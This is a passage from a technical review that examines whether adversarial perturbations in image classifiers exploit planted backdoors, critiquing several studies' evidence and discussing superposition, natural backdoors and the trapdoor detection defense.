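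At a perturbation limit of 32/255, the guidance did not help the search reach the target class. Plain targeted PGD did as well or slightly better for all 12 combinations of dataset and trigger on ResNet-18, although it ran for 20 steps and the guided search ran for 200. With BadNets on Tiny-ImageNet, for example, plain PGD succeeded on 93.2% of images and the guided search on 89.5%. Plain PGD may already follow the backdoor direction, or it may reach the target class equally well in other ways.

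### Whether the perturbations use the backdoor

Targeted PGD often reaches the chosen class in clean, undefended networks too, so showing that a backdoor helps requires comparing the attack's success rates with and without one. Abad and colleagues tested their clean networks only with the triggers, and the networks predicted the target class at a rate near chance. They report no targeted PGD on these networks, so it is unclear how much of its 97–99% success on most backdoored CIFAR-10 networks is due to the backdoor. Aiming PGD at each of the other nine classes in the same backdoored networks would also have been a useful comparison.

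The Input-Aware result is hard to interpret without a clean network for comparison. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, targeted PGD reached class 0 for only 22% of images in the Input-Aware network, but for at least 97% in the other three backdoored networks. If the rate in a clean network were also about 22%, the other backdoors would have made class 0 far easier to reach. If it were about 95%, they would have made little difference, and something about the Input-Aware training would have made the class harder to reach. This second explanation is plausible because the Input-Aware attack trains the network together with the generator that produces its triggers.

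Alignment with the backdoor direction could provide separate evidence only for plain PGD, because Abad and colleagues designed the guided search to align with that direction. Their appendix plots the alignment of both attacks without giving the values. They report that the guided search aligned more closely in every setting, and that the gap grew as they gave its second aim more weight. They then describe the two alignments as similar and conclude that both attacks converge on the same region. This conclusion is hard to assess without the values or a comparison with attacks on other classes.

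#### A direction measured just before the class scores

High values for plain PGD would still be hard to interpret, because Abad and colleagues measured the backdoor direction in the 512 features just before the final layer, where the target-class effect is strongest. The problem is visible in their steering experiment, where the average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to nearly 100% and had already reached about 90% at 0.6 of the trigger's displacement. Abad and colleagues take this smooth rise as evidence that the direction captures the backdoor mechanism.

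However, the final layer's scores are weighted sums of these features. Let a be the features of a clean image, W and b the final layer's weights and biases, d the backdoor direction scaled to length one, s the length of the trigger's displacement, and α the fraction of it that the researchers add. The scores before the softmax are then

W(a + αs·d) + b = (Wa + b) + αs·Wd

Each score changes linearly with α, and the softmax turns the growing gap between the scores into an S-shaped curve. The probabilities at α = 0 and α = 0.6 therefore nearly determine the probability at α = 1. If we treat the 100 test images as one and combine the other nine classes into a single alternative, the log-odds of the target class rise from −2.6 at α = 0 to 2.2 at α = 0.6. Extending that line to α = 1 gives a target-class probability of 99.5%.

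The curve therefore shows that the direction strongly favours the target class. Any direction that raised this class's score enough relative to the others would produce a similar curve, including one built from real images of the class. A successful targeted perturbation must also raise the target class's score relative to the others, so it may align with the backdoor direction in this layer even if it uses ordinary features.

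#### What counts as the backdoor region

Abad and colleagues say that alternative triggers reach the "backdoor region" of the feature space. They first describe this region as lying within the set of features that the network assigns to the target class, but later define it as the whole set. Under the later definition, if the target class is airplane, any real airplane that the network recognises is in the backdoor region. Any successful targeted attack also reaches the region by definition. This is true even for clean networks, although Abad and colleagues conclude from their trigger test that clean networks have no such region.

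The paper's argument that alternative triggers must exist has a similar gap. A network compresses an image into far fewer features, so many different pixel changes can cause the same shift in feature space, probably including the shift the trigger causes. ResNet-18, for example, reduces the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image to 512 features. If this mapping were linear, at least 2,560 independent pixel changes would leave the features unchanged. But the same reasoning applies to every class in a clean network, and it doesn't show that any other change with the trigger's effect stays within ε.

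Abad and colleagues also compute a separate perturbation for each image and network, whereas Sun and colleagues' patches worked on many images. Abad and colleagues suggest looking for a single perturbation that works across images and networks, which they consider the strongest possible evidence for a stable backdoor region. This test would still need a comparison with clean networks, because some universal adversarial perturbations work without a planted backdoor.

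### What survives repair

Abad and colleagues then repaired backdoored networks with two methods and attacked them again. BAN retrains the network while disturbing its neurons, and NAD retrains it to respond to the same parts of an image as a clean "teacher" network. The table shows the share of images that each attack sent to the target class in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Backdoor | Trigger after BAN | Guided search after BAN | Trigger after NAD | Guided search after NAD |
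|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Blended | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| WaNet | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Input-Aware | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

After BAN, the original triggers worked 8–21% of the time and the guided search 74–87%. After NAD, the ranges were 7–10% and 63–85%. The guided search's success rates are high, but lower than the over 90% that the paper's introduction gives for repaired networks. A trigger success rate near 10% may mean that the trigger has no effect, because if the test includes images that belong to class 0, a perfect network would still assign a tenth of all images to it.

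Abad and colleagues conclude that the repairs removed the response to the trigger but left the backdoor in place. In the toy network, a repair might stop the trigger from raising h3 but leave h3's contribution to the airplane score. Part of the backdoor would then have survived, and a perturbation that raised h3 in some other way would still produce "airplane".

But the perturbation might instead raise h2, the ordinary airplane feature. It would then work in the backdoored network, the repaired network and a clean network. If a change in an ablation test disabled the trigger but not the perturbation, we would normally take that as evidence that the two depend on different things. The results after repair therefore don't show that the perturbations use the backdoor, and could equally suggest that they don't use it.

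Running the guided search on a clean network, with class 0 as the target, would help to distinguish these explanations. The search needs a direction to follow, but the researchers could use the one from the backdoored network's trigger or the difference between real class-0 images and others. They had already trained a suitable clean network as the teacher for NAD. A success rate of 60–90% on that network would mean that the repaired networks were no more vulnerable than one that had never had a backdoor. A much lower rate would support the claim that something had survived the repair.

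Abad and colleagues also tried to make networks unlearn the trigger by retraining them for five epochs, or passes through the data, on triggered images with correct labels. This nearly eliminated the response to the trigger, except for the Input-Aware backdoor attack. Perturbations made before the retraining often still worked afterwards, so they did not always depend on weaknesses that the retraining had created. However, five epochs may leave most of the network unchanged, including any ordinary weaknesses that the perturbations exploit.

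The researchers then retrained networks on guided perturbations with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, the same perturbations still succeeded on 96–99% of images for BadNets, Blended and WaNet. The rate for Input-Aware was only 18%, but plain targeted PGD at the same perturbation limit had reached 22% before retraining.

If the perturbations and the trigger depend on the same features, a network that learns to resist one should also resist the other better. This experiment could not test for a shared mechanism in this way because the retraining barely changed how well the perturbations worked. The published table also omits the original trigger's success rate.

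*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) also reports that the original backdoor still exists in repaired networks, and proposes attacks that reactivate it while the networks are in use.

### Conflicting results for untargeted attacks

Abad and colleagues also ran untargeted PGD on their backdoored networks. The backdoor's target class was among the least common predictions on the perturbed images, whereas earlier studies had often found it to be the most common. The table compares the results and the conditions that might explain the difference.

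| | Niu and colleagues | Karayalçin and colleagues | Abad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that reached the target class, CIFAR-10 | Over 40% in the main example | 16–38% at a poisoning rate of 10%, depending on the trigger | 1.03% with WaNet |
| Pattern with more classes | Target class still most common on 43 traffic signs | 0–41% on CIFAR-100 and 3–70% on Tiny-ImageNet, also at 10% poisoning | Not reported |
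| Network | ResNet-18 | Vision transformer | ResNet-18 |
| Training | Trained on the poisoned data | Ready-made backdoored networks from a public collection | Pretrained on ImageNet, then fine-tuned for up to 20 epochs |
| Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images | 94–95% | 95% on average, counting only networks with an ASR of at least 90% | 79% |
| ASR of the triggers on CIFAR-10 | 99–100% | 98% on average in the same networks | 60–97% |
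| Main attack | Limit on the overall (l2) size of the change | 5 steps of PGD, ε = 8/255 | 20 steps of PGD, ε = 8/255 |

The 1.03% is far below the 11% that an even spread would give. All three groups used class 0 as the target in these CIFAR-10 experiments (Niu and colleagues also tested every other class), so the choice of class alone can't explain the conflict. The choice could still matter within Abad and colleagues' networks, which might rarely classify adversarial examples as class 0 even without a backdoor. Untargeted results for clean networks would show whether this happens, but Abad and colleagues don't report them.

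Abad and colleagues think that untargeted PGD crosses the nearest class boundary, and that for most images the backdoor region isn't the nearest. Their WaNet results on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation. With ε = 8/255 and 20 steps, targeted PGD reached class 0 for 99.07% of images and untargeted PGD for 1.03%. So class 0 was within reach for almost every image, but another class was nearly always easier to reach. Small perturbations may therefore be able to activate a backdoor even when the untargeted rate is low.

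This doesn't explain why the target class was so much easier to reach in Niu and colleagues' networks. Several differences between the studies could have contributed:

- **Architecture and number of classes.** Both matter in the comparison with transformers, but they can't easily explain the gap between Niu and colleagues and Abad and colleagues. Both groups attacked versions of ResNet-18 trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

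- **Trigger strength.** WaNet had an ASR of 99.5% in Niu and colleagues' network but only 60.3% in Abad and colleagues' ResNet-18. A weakly learned trigger may leave little for PGD to exploit. In Karayalçin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 transformers, the share of attacks reaching WaNet's target class rose from 11% at a poisoning rate of 1% to 35% at 5% and 38% at 10%. But Abad and colleagues' BadNets trigger had an ASR of 97.3%, and they found no preference for its target class either.

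- **Pretraining and accuracy.** Abad and colleagues fine-tuned networks that had already learned general features from ImageNet, so poisoning may have changed the early layers less. Their networks were also much less accurate. If an image is already close to being misclassified, PGD can push it into a neighbouring class before the backdoor has much influence.

- **Attack settings.** Niu and colleagues' l2 limit might make some triggers easier to imitate. They say that a limit on each pixel value gave the same pattern, however, and Karayalçin and colleagues found a share of 38% for WaNet with the same ε that Abad and colleagues used. The number of steps also differed. PGD keeps increasing the loss after the first error, so a longer attack may carry an image through one wrong class and into another.

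None of the three studies varied any of these factors on its own. Some of the conflict may also come from differences between individual networks. In Karayalçin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 transformers with a BPP trigger, the share of untargeted attacks that reached the target class was 32% at a 1% poisoning rate, 59% at 5% and 21% at 10%. The architecture, dataset, trigger and attack settings were the same, and the share did not rise or fall steadily with the poisoning rate.

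To find the cause, researchers could train several ResNet-18 networks on the same poisoned images, half from random weights and half from ImageNet weights, and attack them all with the same version of PGD. Attacking clean networks trained in both ways would show how often the attacks reach class 0 without a backdoor. If the attacks exceeded that rate only in backdoored networks that started from random weights, pretraining would be the likely explanation. If the results varied as much within each group as between the groups, results from a single backdoored network would be weak evidence about backdoors in general.

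## Why the two mechanisms might overlap

In some backdoored networks, adversarial perturbations move the activations strongly along the backdoor direction, and in others they hardly do. An explanation should account for both results. Researchers have suggested that triggers resemble the faint patterns networks already rely on, that networks store several features in the same dimensions, and that poisoning lets a smaller change to the image cause an error. More than one of these explanations could be true, but they predict overlap under different conditions.

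### A trigger as a planted non-robust feature

Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that networks rely on non-robust features, patterns that predict the label but that people don't notice and small perturbations can change. In their best-known experiment, they perturbed images towards a wrong class, labelled them as that class and trained a new network on them. The new network learned to classify ordinary images correctly, although its training labels looked wrong to a person. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that help to recognise the classes in ordinary images.

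A faint trigger is a non-robust feature that an attacker put there. Poisoning makes the trigger predictive of the target class, so PGD can add it like any other non-robust feature. A large patch is just as predictive but too big to add within ε, which fits the finding that perturbations rarely imitate visible triggers. If this explanation is right, overlap should also increase with the poisoning rate, because the trigger then predicts the label of more training images.

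A version of the same experiment could test the idea on a backdoored network. A researcher would use that network to perturb clean images towards randomly chosen classes, label each image with its chosen class and train a new network on them. If the new network assigned triggered images to the target class, the perturbations must share something with the trigger. Perturbations computed on a clean network would be the control.

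In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can tell a trigger from a naturally occurring feature. To illustrate this, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures, which remained plausible and correctly labelled. After a network was trained on these pictures, adding a hat to a picture from another class shifted its prediction towards "cat". Similarly, adding a tennis ball to an ordinary ImageNet picture can produce the label "tennis ball", even when nobody has tampered with the training data.

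Since a defender has to assume something, Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They define strength by the effect of one more example. Let g(k) be the average output for images with a given feature, from networks whose training data contained exactly k images with that feature. The strength is then

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

In one experiment, researchers put a red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, relabelled those images, and trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the data. The more of these images a network had trained on, the more strongly it responded to the square, while its output on clean images stayed the same.

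They then tested the assumption in eight attack settings. In seven, the estimated strength of the trigger feature separated poisoned from clean training images almost perfectly. In the remaining setting, each random half already contained so many triggered images that one more made no difference. Training on smaller subsets solved the problem.

This kind of strength doesn't determine whether PGD can exploit a feature. A red square is strong because the network can learn it from a few examples, but a small perturbation may be unable to reproduce it. The argument is also about training images rather than activations. Two patterns can predict a class equally well even though the network detects them in different layers, so it doesn't follow that a trigger and a natural feature share a mechanism.

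### Features that share dimensions

Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. This works when each feature is absent from most images, because few features are then present at once to disrupt each other. Each feature i has a direction fᵢ, and with more features than dimensions, these directions can't all be at right angles. When fᵢ and fⱼ aren't at right angles, raising feature i by aᵢ also appears to raise feature j by aᵢ(fᵢ · fⱼ), an effect called interference.

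Suppose a layer with only two neurons stores the toy network's cat, airplane and trigger features in directions 120 degrees apart. Lowering the cat feature by 1 moves the activations by 0.5 along the trigger direction. The cosine between this movement and the backdoor direction is 0.5, although the perturbation added nothing that resembles the trigger.

An attack can also combine many small effects. If 200 features each have a dot product of 0.05 with the trigger direction, raising each by 0.1 moves the activations as far along that direction as raising the trigger feature by 1.

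*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that small models became more vulnerable to adversarial perturbations as they stored more features per dimension, but left open how much this matters in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended the experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Their small models compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and are trained to reconstruct them. A model stores more features when each is rarer, so they trained 30 models on data in which each feature was present between 10% and 100% of the time.

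These models' vulnerability to perturbations one tenth as long as the average input rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where models stored features in opposite pairs. Training models on a mixture of clean and perturbed inputs, in turn, reduced the number of features they stored per dimension. In one pair of models compared in detail, the model without this training had about twice as much interference on average.

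Researchers can't yet directly set the amount of superposition in real networks, so Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that approximate a layer's activations using a few features from a long list. The approximations were more accurate for adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks, which is what less superposition would produce. In the last stage of the network, PGD raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, while the single-step attack raised it only to 128. However, the layer sizes in the paper match the larger ResNet-50, so it isn't certain which network these figures come from.

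*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also links superposition to adversarial vulnerability, using synthetic toy models and public datasets. Gorton and Lewis think superposition can explain the relabelling experiment too, if perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether non-robust features or superposition is the better explanation.

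Gorton and Lewis did not study backdoors, but in a backdoored network, interference should give many perturbations some alignment with the backdoor direction, whichever class they reach. The SSBA transformer on CIFAR-10 fits this, because perturbations had almost the same average cosine whether or not they reached the target class. The SSBA transformer on Tiny-ImageNet fits less well, because perturbations that reached the target class were much better aligned than the others. Interference could contribute to the alignment of both groups, but it doesn't explain the difference between them.

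A sparse autoencoder trained on a backdoored network's activations could help distinguish a shared detector from interference. If a PGD perturbation raised one feature that the trigger also raises and changed few others, it would be activating the trigger's own detector. If it raised hundreds of unrelated features that together pushed the activations along the backdoor direction, interference would be the better explanation.

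### The shortest route to an error

Poisoning might also bring the target class closer to clean images than other classes are. For small changes, the distance from an image of class y to the boundary with class k is roughly

dₖ = (s_y − sₖ) / ‖∇ₓ(s_y − sₖ)‖

where s_y and sₖ are the class scores before the softmax. The numerator is the lead that the correct class has, and the denominator measures how quickly a change to the picture can reduce it.

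For example, suppose "cat" leads "dog" by 4 and the gradient of that lead has length 2, so the boundary with "dog" is 2 away. "Cat" leads "airplane" by 6 and the gradient of that lead has length 1, so the boundary with "airplane" is 6 away. If poisoning leaves the lead over "airplane" at 6 but increases its gradient's length to 4, that boundary is only 1.5 away. An untargeted attack that used to end at "dog" will now probably end at "airplane".

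In a network with many classes, some other boundary may be only 1 away. The untargeted attack would then cross that boundary, although a targeted attack with a limit of 1.5 could still reach "airplane". Abad and colleagues found this pattern with WaNet on CIFAR-10. Niu and colleagues suggest a version of the same idea, that attacks search for "backdoor neurons". Some defenders deliberately plant such shortcuts as trapdoors for attackers.

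The number of classes can't fully explain the results, though. Tiny-ImageNet has twice as many classes as CIFAR-100, yet perturbations reached the SSBA target class far more often on Tiny-ImageNet. Researchers could measure each image's distance to every class by attacking it towards each class in turn, increasing ε gradually and recording the smallest value that works. If the shortest-route explanation is right, the target class should usually be the nearest one in the Tiny-ImageNet network and rarely the nearest in the CIFAR-100 network.

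A shortcut also has to affect the gradient before PGD can follow it. In the BadNets traffic-sign network, Gu and colleagues found neurons that were active only when the trigger was present. In most convolutional networks, an inactive neuron outputs zero and passes on no gradient, so the gradient on a clean image would not reflect a shortcut through these neurons. PGD would find the shortcut only if its other changes happened to activate those neurons.

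*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) gives an extreme theoretical case. For an input with d entries, the size of the change that activates the planted backdoor grows as a small power of d, compared with √d for natural adversarial examples. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, d^0.1 is about 2 and √d is about 55, ignoring constant factors. A backdoor can therefore be very close to every image, but only someone with a secret key can work out the change that activates it. The attacker in this construction controls the whole training process, so the result doesn't describe ordinary poisoning.

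### What the linear theorem guarantees

Niu and colleagues support their explanation with a theorem about logistic regression, which computes each class score as a weighted sum of the pixels. The theorem assumes that the attacker adds the same pattern P to ℓ training images and that the classifier separates the K classes of clean training images with a margin of at least τ. It also assumes that the training images occupy fewer dimensions than there are pixels, and it restricts the size of the perturbation. Mu and colleagues, who published the same bound earlier, explain that the margin must be large enough that a small change in the trained weights doesn't change the classifications.

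If r is the adversarial perturbation and r_P is its projection onto the direction of P, the theorem states that

|r_P| / |r| ≥ (√2 − 1)ℓ|P|² / √[ (√2 − 1)²ℓ²|P|⁴ + (ℓ|P|² + √2·K/(e^τ + K))² ]

The left side is the share of the perturbation's length that lies along the trigger, or the size of the cosine between the two.

If ℓ|P|² = 10, K = 10 and τ = 5, the numerator is 0.414 × 10 = 4.14. The last term under the root contains 14.14/(148.4 + 10) = 0.09, so the denominator is √(4.14² + 10.09²) = 10.91. The guaranteed share is 4.14/10.91, or 0.38.

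A stronger trigger barely improves this. With the same K and τ, the bound changes as follows:

| ℓ\|P\|² | Guaranteed share along P |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.383 |

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by ℓ|P|² turns the bound into (√2 − 1) / √[(√2 − 1)² + (1 + c)²], where c is a positive number that shrinks towards zero as the trigger gets stronger. Even with c = 0, the bound is only 0.383, which corresponds to an angle of 67.5 degrees between the perturbation and the trigger.

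Niu and colleagues conclude that the perturbation is "very similar" to the trigger, but the theorem guarantees much less. At 67.5 degrees, only 15% of the perturbation's squared length lies along the trigger. The cosine at that angle is still about 0.38, far above the 0.02 or so that is typical for two random directions in 3,072 dimensions. The true alignment may be higher, since the theorem gives only a lower limit.

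The bound can't explain why overlap varies between networks either. Suppose an attacker poisons 500 CIFAR-10 images, or 1% of the training set, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A 3 × 3 patch that turns black pixels white gives ℓ|P|² = 13,500, while a faint pattern that shifts every value by 4/255 gives about 380. The bound is about 0.383 for both, and poisoning ten times as many images wouldn't change it. But in the transformers, alignment depended heavily on the trigger and the poisoning rate. The bound also concerns pixels, so it can't be compared directly with cosines measured in a transformer's hidden layers.

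### Universal perturbations and natural backdoors

PGD computes a separate perturbation for each image, but some other adversarial attacks on clean networks apply the same change to many images, which makes them much more like backdoor triggers. A universal adversarial perturbation is a single pattern that causes errors on many images, usually with a limit on how much each pixel can change and no particular target class. A natural backdoor is a trigger-like change, such as a patch or a colour filter, that makes the network assign most images to one chosen class even though nobody poisoned the training data.

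Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, searched for natural backdoors in 54 clean networks that they had downloaded from public sources. Forty of these were image classifiers, half trained on ImageNet and half on CIFAR-10, and the rest worked with text. For triggers that change pixels directly, the search adjusted a mask m and a pattern δ in

g(x) = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ

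where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The mask determines where and how strongly the pattern replaces the picture. The search rewarded changes that produced the target class and penalised large ones. A result counted only if the change was no larger than that of a comparable planted trigger.

Tao and colleagues found 315 natural backdoors, at least one in every network they examined. In one ImageNet network, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture made the network predict the target class for 93.8% of the 50,000 validation images. For comparison, they show a planted patch from a different network that covers 4.6% of the picture.

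Sun and colleagues' hand-picked patches rarely worked on clean ImageNet networks, but Tao and colleagues optimised theirs for the target class. The apparent difference between clean and backdoored networks therefore depends partly on how hard someone searches for effective patches.

The success rates also depended on the type of trigger. The highest rates Tao and colleagues found for each type in the 20 clean CIFAR-10 networks averaged 88% for patches, 86% for Blended, 69% for SIG and 58% for Input-Aware, but only 32% for WaNet, which warps the image. They think this is because such warps don't occur in real pictures. If so, poisoning with WaNet teaches a network something it wouldn't have learned from clean data, while poisoning with a patch may strengthen a weakness that already exists.

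The training data seem to be an important cause of networks' vulnerability to patches. Tao and colleagues trained three networks, each on a random 80% of the data, and searched each for a patch that would make it classify images of one chosen class as another. A patch found in one network worked on 81–96% of images in the other two, and all the patches were mostly blue. They suspect that the networks had learned similar misleading low-level features. This fits the idea of non-robust features, though any two of the training sets would have shared about 80% of their images. Repeating the experiment with training sets that share no images would show whether the vulnerability comes from particular images or from the classes in general.

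### A common mechanism or a common effect

Tao and colleagues define a backdoor by its effect. The network must classify ordinary images accurately, the same change must make it assign most images to the target class, and a person must still see the original object in the changed images. This definition covers both planted and natural backdoors, but it doesn't specify what happens inside the network, so the two kinds could work through different features.

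Three programs designed to find planted backdoors found 24, 53 and 65 natural ones in the same networks, far fewer than 315. Everything they found was a patch, so they may have missed the others because of the shape of the trigger rather than a difference in the activations. These results therefore don't settle whether natural backdoors work differently from planted ones.

A natural trigger lets researchers run the earlier tests on a clean network. Because the trigger works on many images, they can calculate a direction for it as they do for a planted trigger. They can then check whether ordinary PGD perturbations that reach the same class move middle-layer activations along that direction, and whether ablating the direction stops the perturbations from working. If ablation did stop them, and the network could still recognise real images of the class, natural triggers and ordinary adversarial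 perturbations would share a mechanism without any poisoning.

To find out whether planted triggers also share this mechanism, researchers would have to compare planted and natural triggers inside one backdoored network. The natural trigger should aim at the same target class but change the image in a different way, such as with a colour filter if the backdoor uses a patch. If researchers searched for the natural trigger before poisoning, then retrained the same network on poisoned data, the comparison would show whether the planted trigger reuses an existing weakness or creates a new one.

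One result suggests that poisoning can create weaknesses that clean networks lack. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested single-pixel triggers in *TrojanZoo*, a platform for comparing backdoor attacks and defences, and allowed accuracy on clean images to fall by at most five percentage points. An attack that optimises the trigger and the network together still had an attack success rate of 99.7%, while one based on reflections reached 77.7%. They conclude that universal single-pixel perturbations often exist for backdoored networks but not for clean ones.

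This inference comes from pixels planted as triggers, so it is weak evidence about what an adversarial search would find. A direct comparison on CIFAR-10 would take little compute. A 32 × 32 image has 1,024 pixel positions, and trying eight colours at each, with every channel at its minimum or maximum, gives 8,192 candidates. Testing them all on a clean network and a backdoored one would show how much the two networks differ, and whether pixels other than the planted one also lead to the target class.

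## Catching one attack by the activation pattern of the other

If poisoning creates a short route to the target class that adversarial searches tend to find, a network's owner could plant such a route on purpose and watch for perturbations that use it. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) built a defense on this idea in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*. They plant backdoors, which they call trapdoors, and flag any input whose activations resemble a trapdoor's. Other researchers have done the reverse, using detectors designed for adversarial examples to catch images that contain backdoor triggers.

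### Planting a backdoor as bait

The defense assumes that an attacker has the network's weights but neither the training data nor the detector. The owner prepares the network in four steps:

1. Choose the classes to protect, which can be one class or all of them.
2. Make a faint pattern for each protected class, add it to some training images and label them as that class. Training then proceeds as for an ordinary backdoor.
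3. Run many images with the pattern through the trained network and average their activations just before the softmax. This average is the trapdoor's signature.
4. Measure the cosine similarity between clean images' activations and the signature, and set a threshold that only a chosen share of clean images exceeds.

When the network is in use, the detector flags any input that scores above the threshold. If every class has a trapdoor, the detector uses the signature of the class the network predicted.

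To protect a single class, Shan and colleagues used a 6 × 6 square of random noise in the bottom right corner, mixed into the image at a ratio of 0.1. To protect every class, they gave each class its own set of five scattered 3 × 3 squares. At a ratio of 0.1, the pattern can change a colour value by at most about 25 levels, so it is much fainter than a BadNets patch.

In the toy network, if the only original class is "cat", the detector's signature is the triggered cat's features, (2, 0, 3). The cosine similarity to this signature is 0.99 for adversarial example A, 0.87 for C, 0.55 for the clean cat, 0.18 for B and 0 for the real airplane. A threshold of 0.7 would catch A and C, which raise the trigger feature, and miss B, which raises the ordinary airplane feature. But C's error doesn't depend on the trigger feature, so a flag shows that an input resembles the trapdoor's effect, not that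 the trapdoor caused the error.

### What the theorem proves

Shan and colleagues support the defense with a theorem that makes two assumptions. The first is that the model classifies an image with the trapdoor added as the protected class with probability at least 1 − μ, where μ is small. The second is that the adversarial example's features are very similar to those of the original image with the trapdoor added, with a cosine similarity close to 1. Under these assumptions, the model also classifies the adversarial example as the protected class with probability at least 1 − μ.

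A second version allows the attacker's images to come from a different source than the owner's. If the probability of any event differs by at most ρ between the two sources, the guarantee falls to 1 − (μ + ρ). With μ = 0.03 and ρ = 0.05, for example, it is 92%.

Both versions of the theorem assume that the adversarial example is similar to the trapdoor. The theorem shows that perturbations which imitate the trapdoor's features will succeed, but not that a search will find such perturbations. Shan and colleagues acknowledge this in a note on the theorem's limits, although their abstract claims a proof that trapdoors shape adversarial attacks. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) repeats the abstract's claim. All the evidence that perturbations follow trapdoors comes from the experiments.

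### Detection rates and cost

Shan and colleagues ran six targeted attacks on networks that recognise handwritten digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 images and the faces of 1,283 people. The attacks were PGD, C&W, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), Elastic Net, BPDA and SPSA. Elastic Net is a variant of C&W that also penalises the sum of the absolute pixel changes. BPDA substitutes a smooth approximation for any part of a network that blocks gradients. SPSA estimates a useful direction from small random steps instead of using gradients. Without the detector, nearly all of these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

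The table shows the share of adversarial examples that the detector caught at a false-positive rate of 5%. The first figure in each cell is for networks with one protected class, averaged over different choices of that class, and the second is for networks with every class protected.

| Attack | Digits | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100% / 100% | 100% / 98.1% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
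| C&W | 95.0% / 96.8% | 96.3% / 95.6% | 100% / 94.0% | 97.5% / 98.7% |
| Elastic Net | 96.7% / 98.6% | 100% / 96.5% | 97.0% / 94.0% | 98.8% / 98.2% |
| BPDA | 100% / 100% | 100% / 97.6% | 100% / 99.4% | 100% / 97.5% |
| SPSA | 100% / 100% | 93.8% / 97.2% | 100% / 100% | 96.8% / 96.3% |
| FGSM | 100% / 94.1% | 100% / 98.3% | 96.4% / 97.3% | 97.0% / 94.8% |

Protecting every class with trapdoors lowered accuracy on clean images only slightly, from 99.2% to 98.6% for digits, from 97.3% to 96.3% for traffic signs, from 87.3% to 86.9% for CIFAR-10 and from 99.4% to 98.8% for faces.

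False alarms are a bigger practical problem. If 100 of 100,000 inputs were adversarial, a detector with these rates would catch about 97 of them and flag about 5,000 clean images. At a false-positive rate of 2%, it would flag about 2,000 clean images, and the lowest detection rate with every class protected would be 88.3%.

### Why planting the mechanism is informative

Most of the evidence on overlap comes from comparing activations in networks that already have a backdoor. Shan and colleagues instead planted a backdoor, which they call a trapdoor, and observed how adversarial perturbations changed. The attacks had no information about the trapdoor except what the weights contained, so if the perturbations start to match its activation pattern once it is planted, the planting must have caused the match.

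Two comparisons support this. In a traffic-sign network without a trapdoor, similarity to the signature did not clearly separate adversarial examples from clean images. In the second comparison, retraining a traffic-sign network to remove its trapdoor cut the trapdoor's success rate from 99% to about 2%. The detector then caught only 7.42% of the adversarial examples computed on the retrained network, barely more than the 5% of clean images it flags.

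Neither comparison rules out the target-class effect. In a network that never learned the trapdoor, images with the pattern keep their original labels, so the signature is unrelated to the protected class. There is then no reason to expect adversarial examples that reach that class to match the signature, even if the match in the trapdoored network came only from the shared label.

The result after retraining has a different weakness. At most 6.7% of the retrained networks' adversarial examples succeeded against the original trapdoored networks. If the detector used the original network's activations, it was mostly examining failed attacks, which would stay close to their original classes anyway.

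### Whether the shared label explains the match

A better control is to run the detector on real images of the protected class. If the label alone produced the match, the detector would flag these images too.

The results for a single protected class don't settle this. The traffic-sign dataset has 43 classes, so an average class makes up 2.3% of the images. If the false-positive rate is computed over all clean images, a detector could flag every clean image of the protected class and still have a false-positive rate below 5%.

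The results with every class protected are more convincing. The detector compares any image classified as a stop sign with the stop-sign trapdoor's signature, whether the image shows a real stop sign or a different sign altered by an attack. It accepts about 95% of clean images and flags 94–100% of adversarial examples. The shared label can't explain such a large difference.

Adversarial examples also differ from real images of the class in being misclassified, but the CIFAR-10 results suggest that the detector does not simply recognise mistakes. The trapdoored network is 86.9% accurate, so it misclassifies about 1,310 of the 10,000 clean test images. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the detector flags only 500 of the 10,000. Even if all 500 were mistakes, it would have missed about 810 others, or 62% of the network's mistakes on clean images, while catching at least 94% of the adversarial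 examples.

The match also appears well before the output. Shan and colleagues computed signatures from different layers of the traffic-sign network, which has six convolutional layers and two others. Signatures from any layer after the first two caught more than 96% of C&W examples at a false-positive rate of 5%. A random sample of about 900 neurons from these later layers worked as well. The trapdoor's effect must therefore be spread across much of the network rather than confined to a few shared "backdoor neurons".

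These results are good evidence that standard targeted attacks on these networks activate much of what the trapdoor activates. They don't show that the errors depend on this shared activation, which would require an ablation test that is missing both here and for vision transformers.

### How far the result carries over

The owner of a network can choose conditions that favour overlap. Shan and colleagues used faint patterns and trained the network until the patterns worked on at least 97% of images. They report adding one trapdoored image for every ten clean ones in three of the tasks, although a table in the paper lists one for every two. When they added fewer than about 3% trapdoored images in the traffic sign task, the network failed to learn the trapdoor and detection also failed. Alignment with the backdoor direction was also generally weaker at low poisoning rates in vision transformers.

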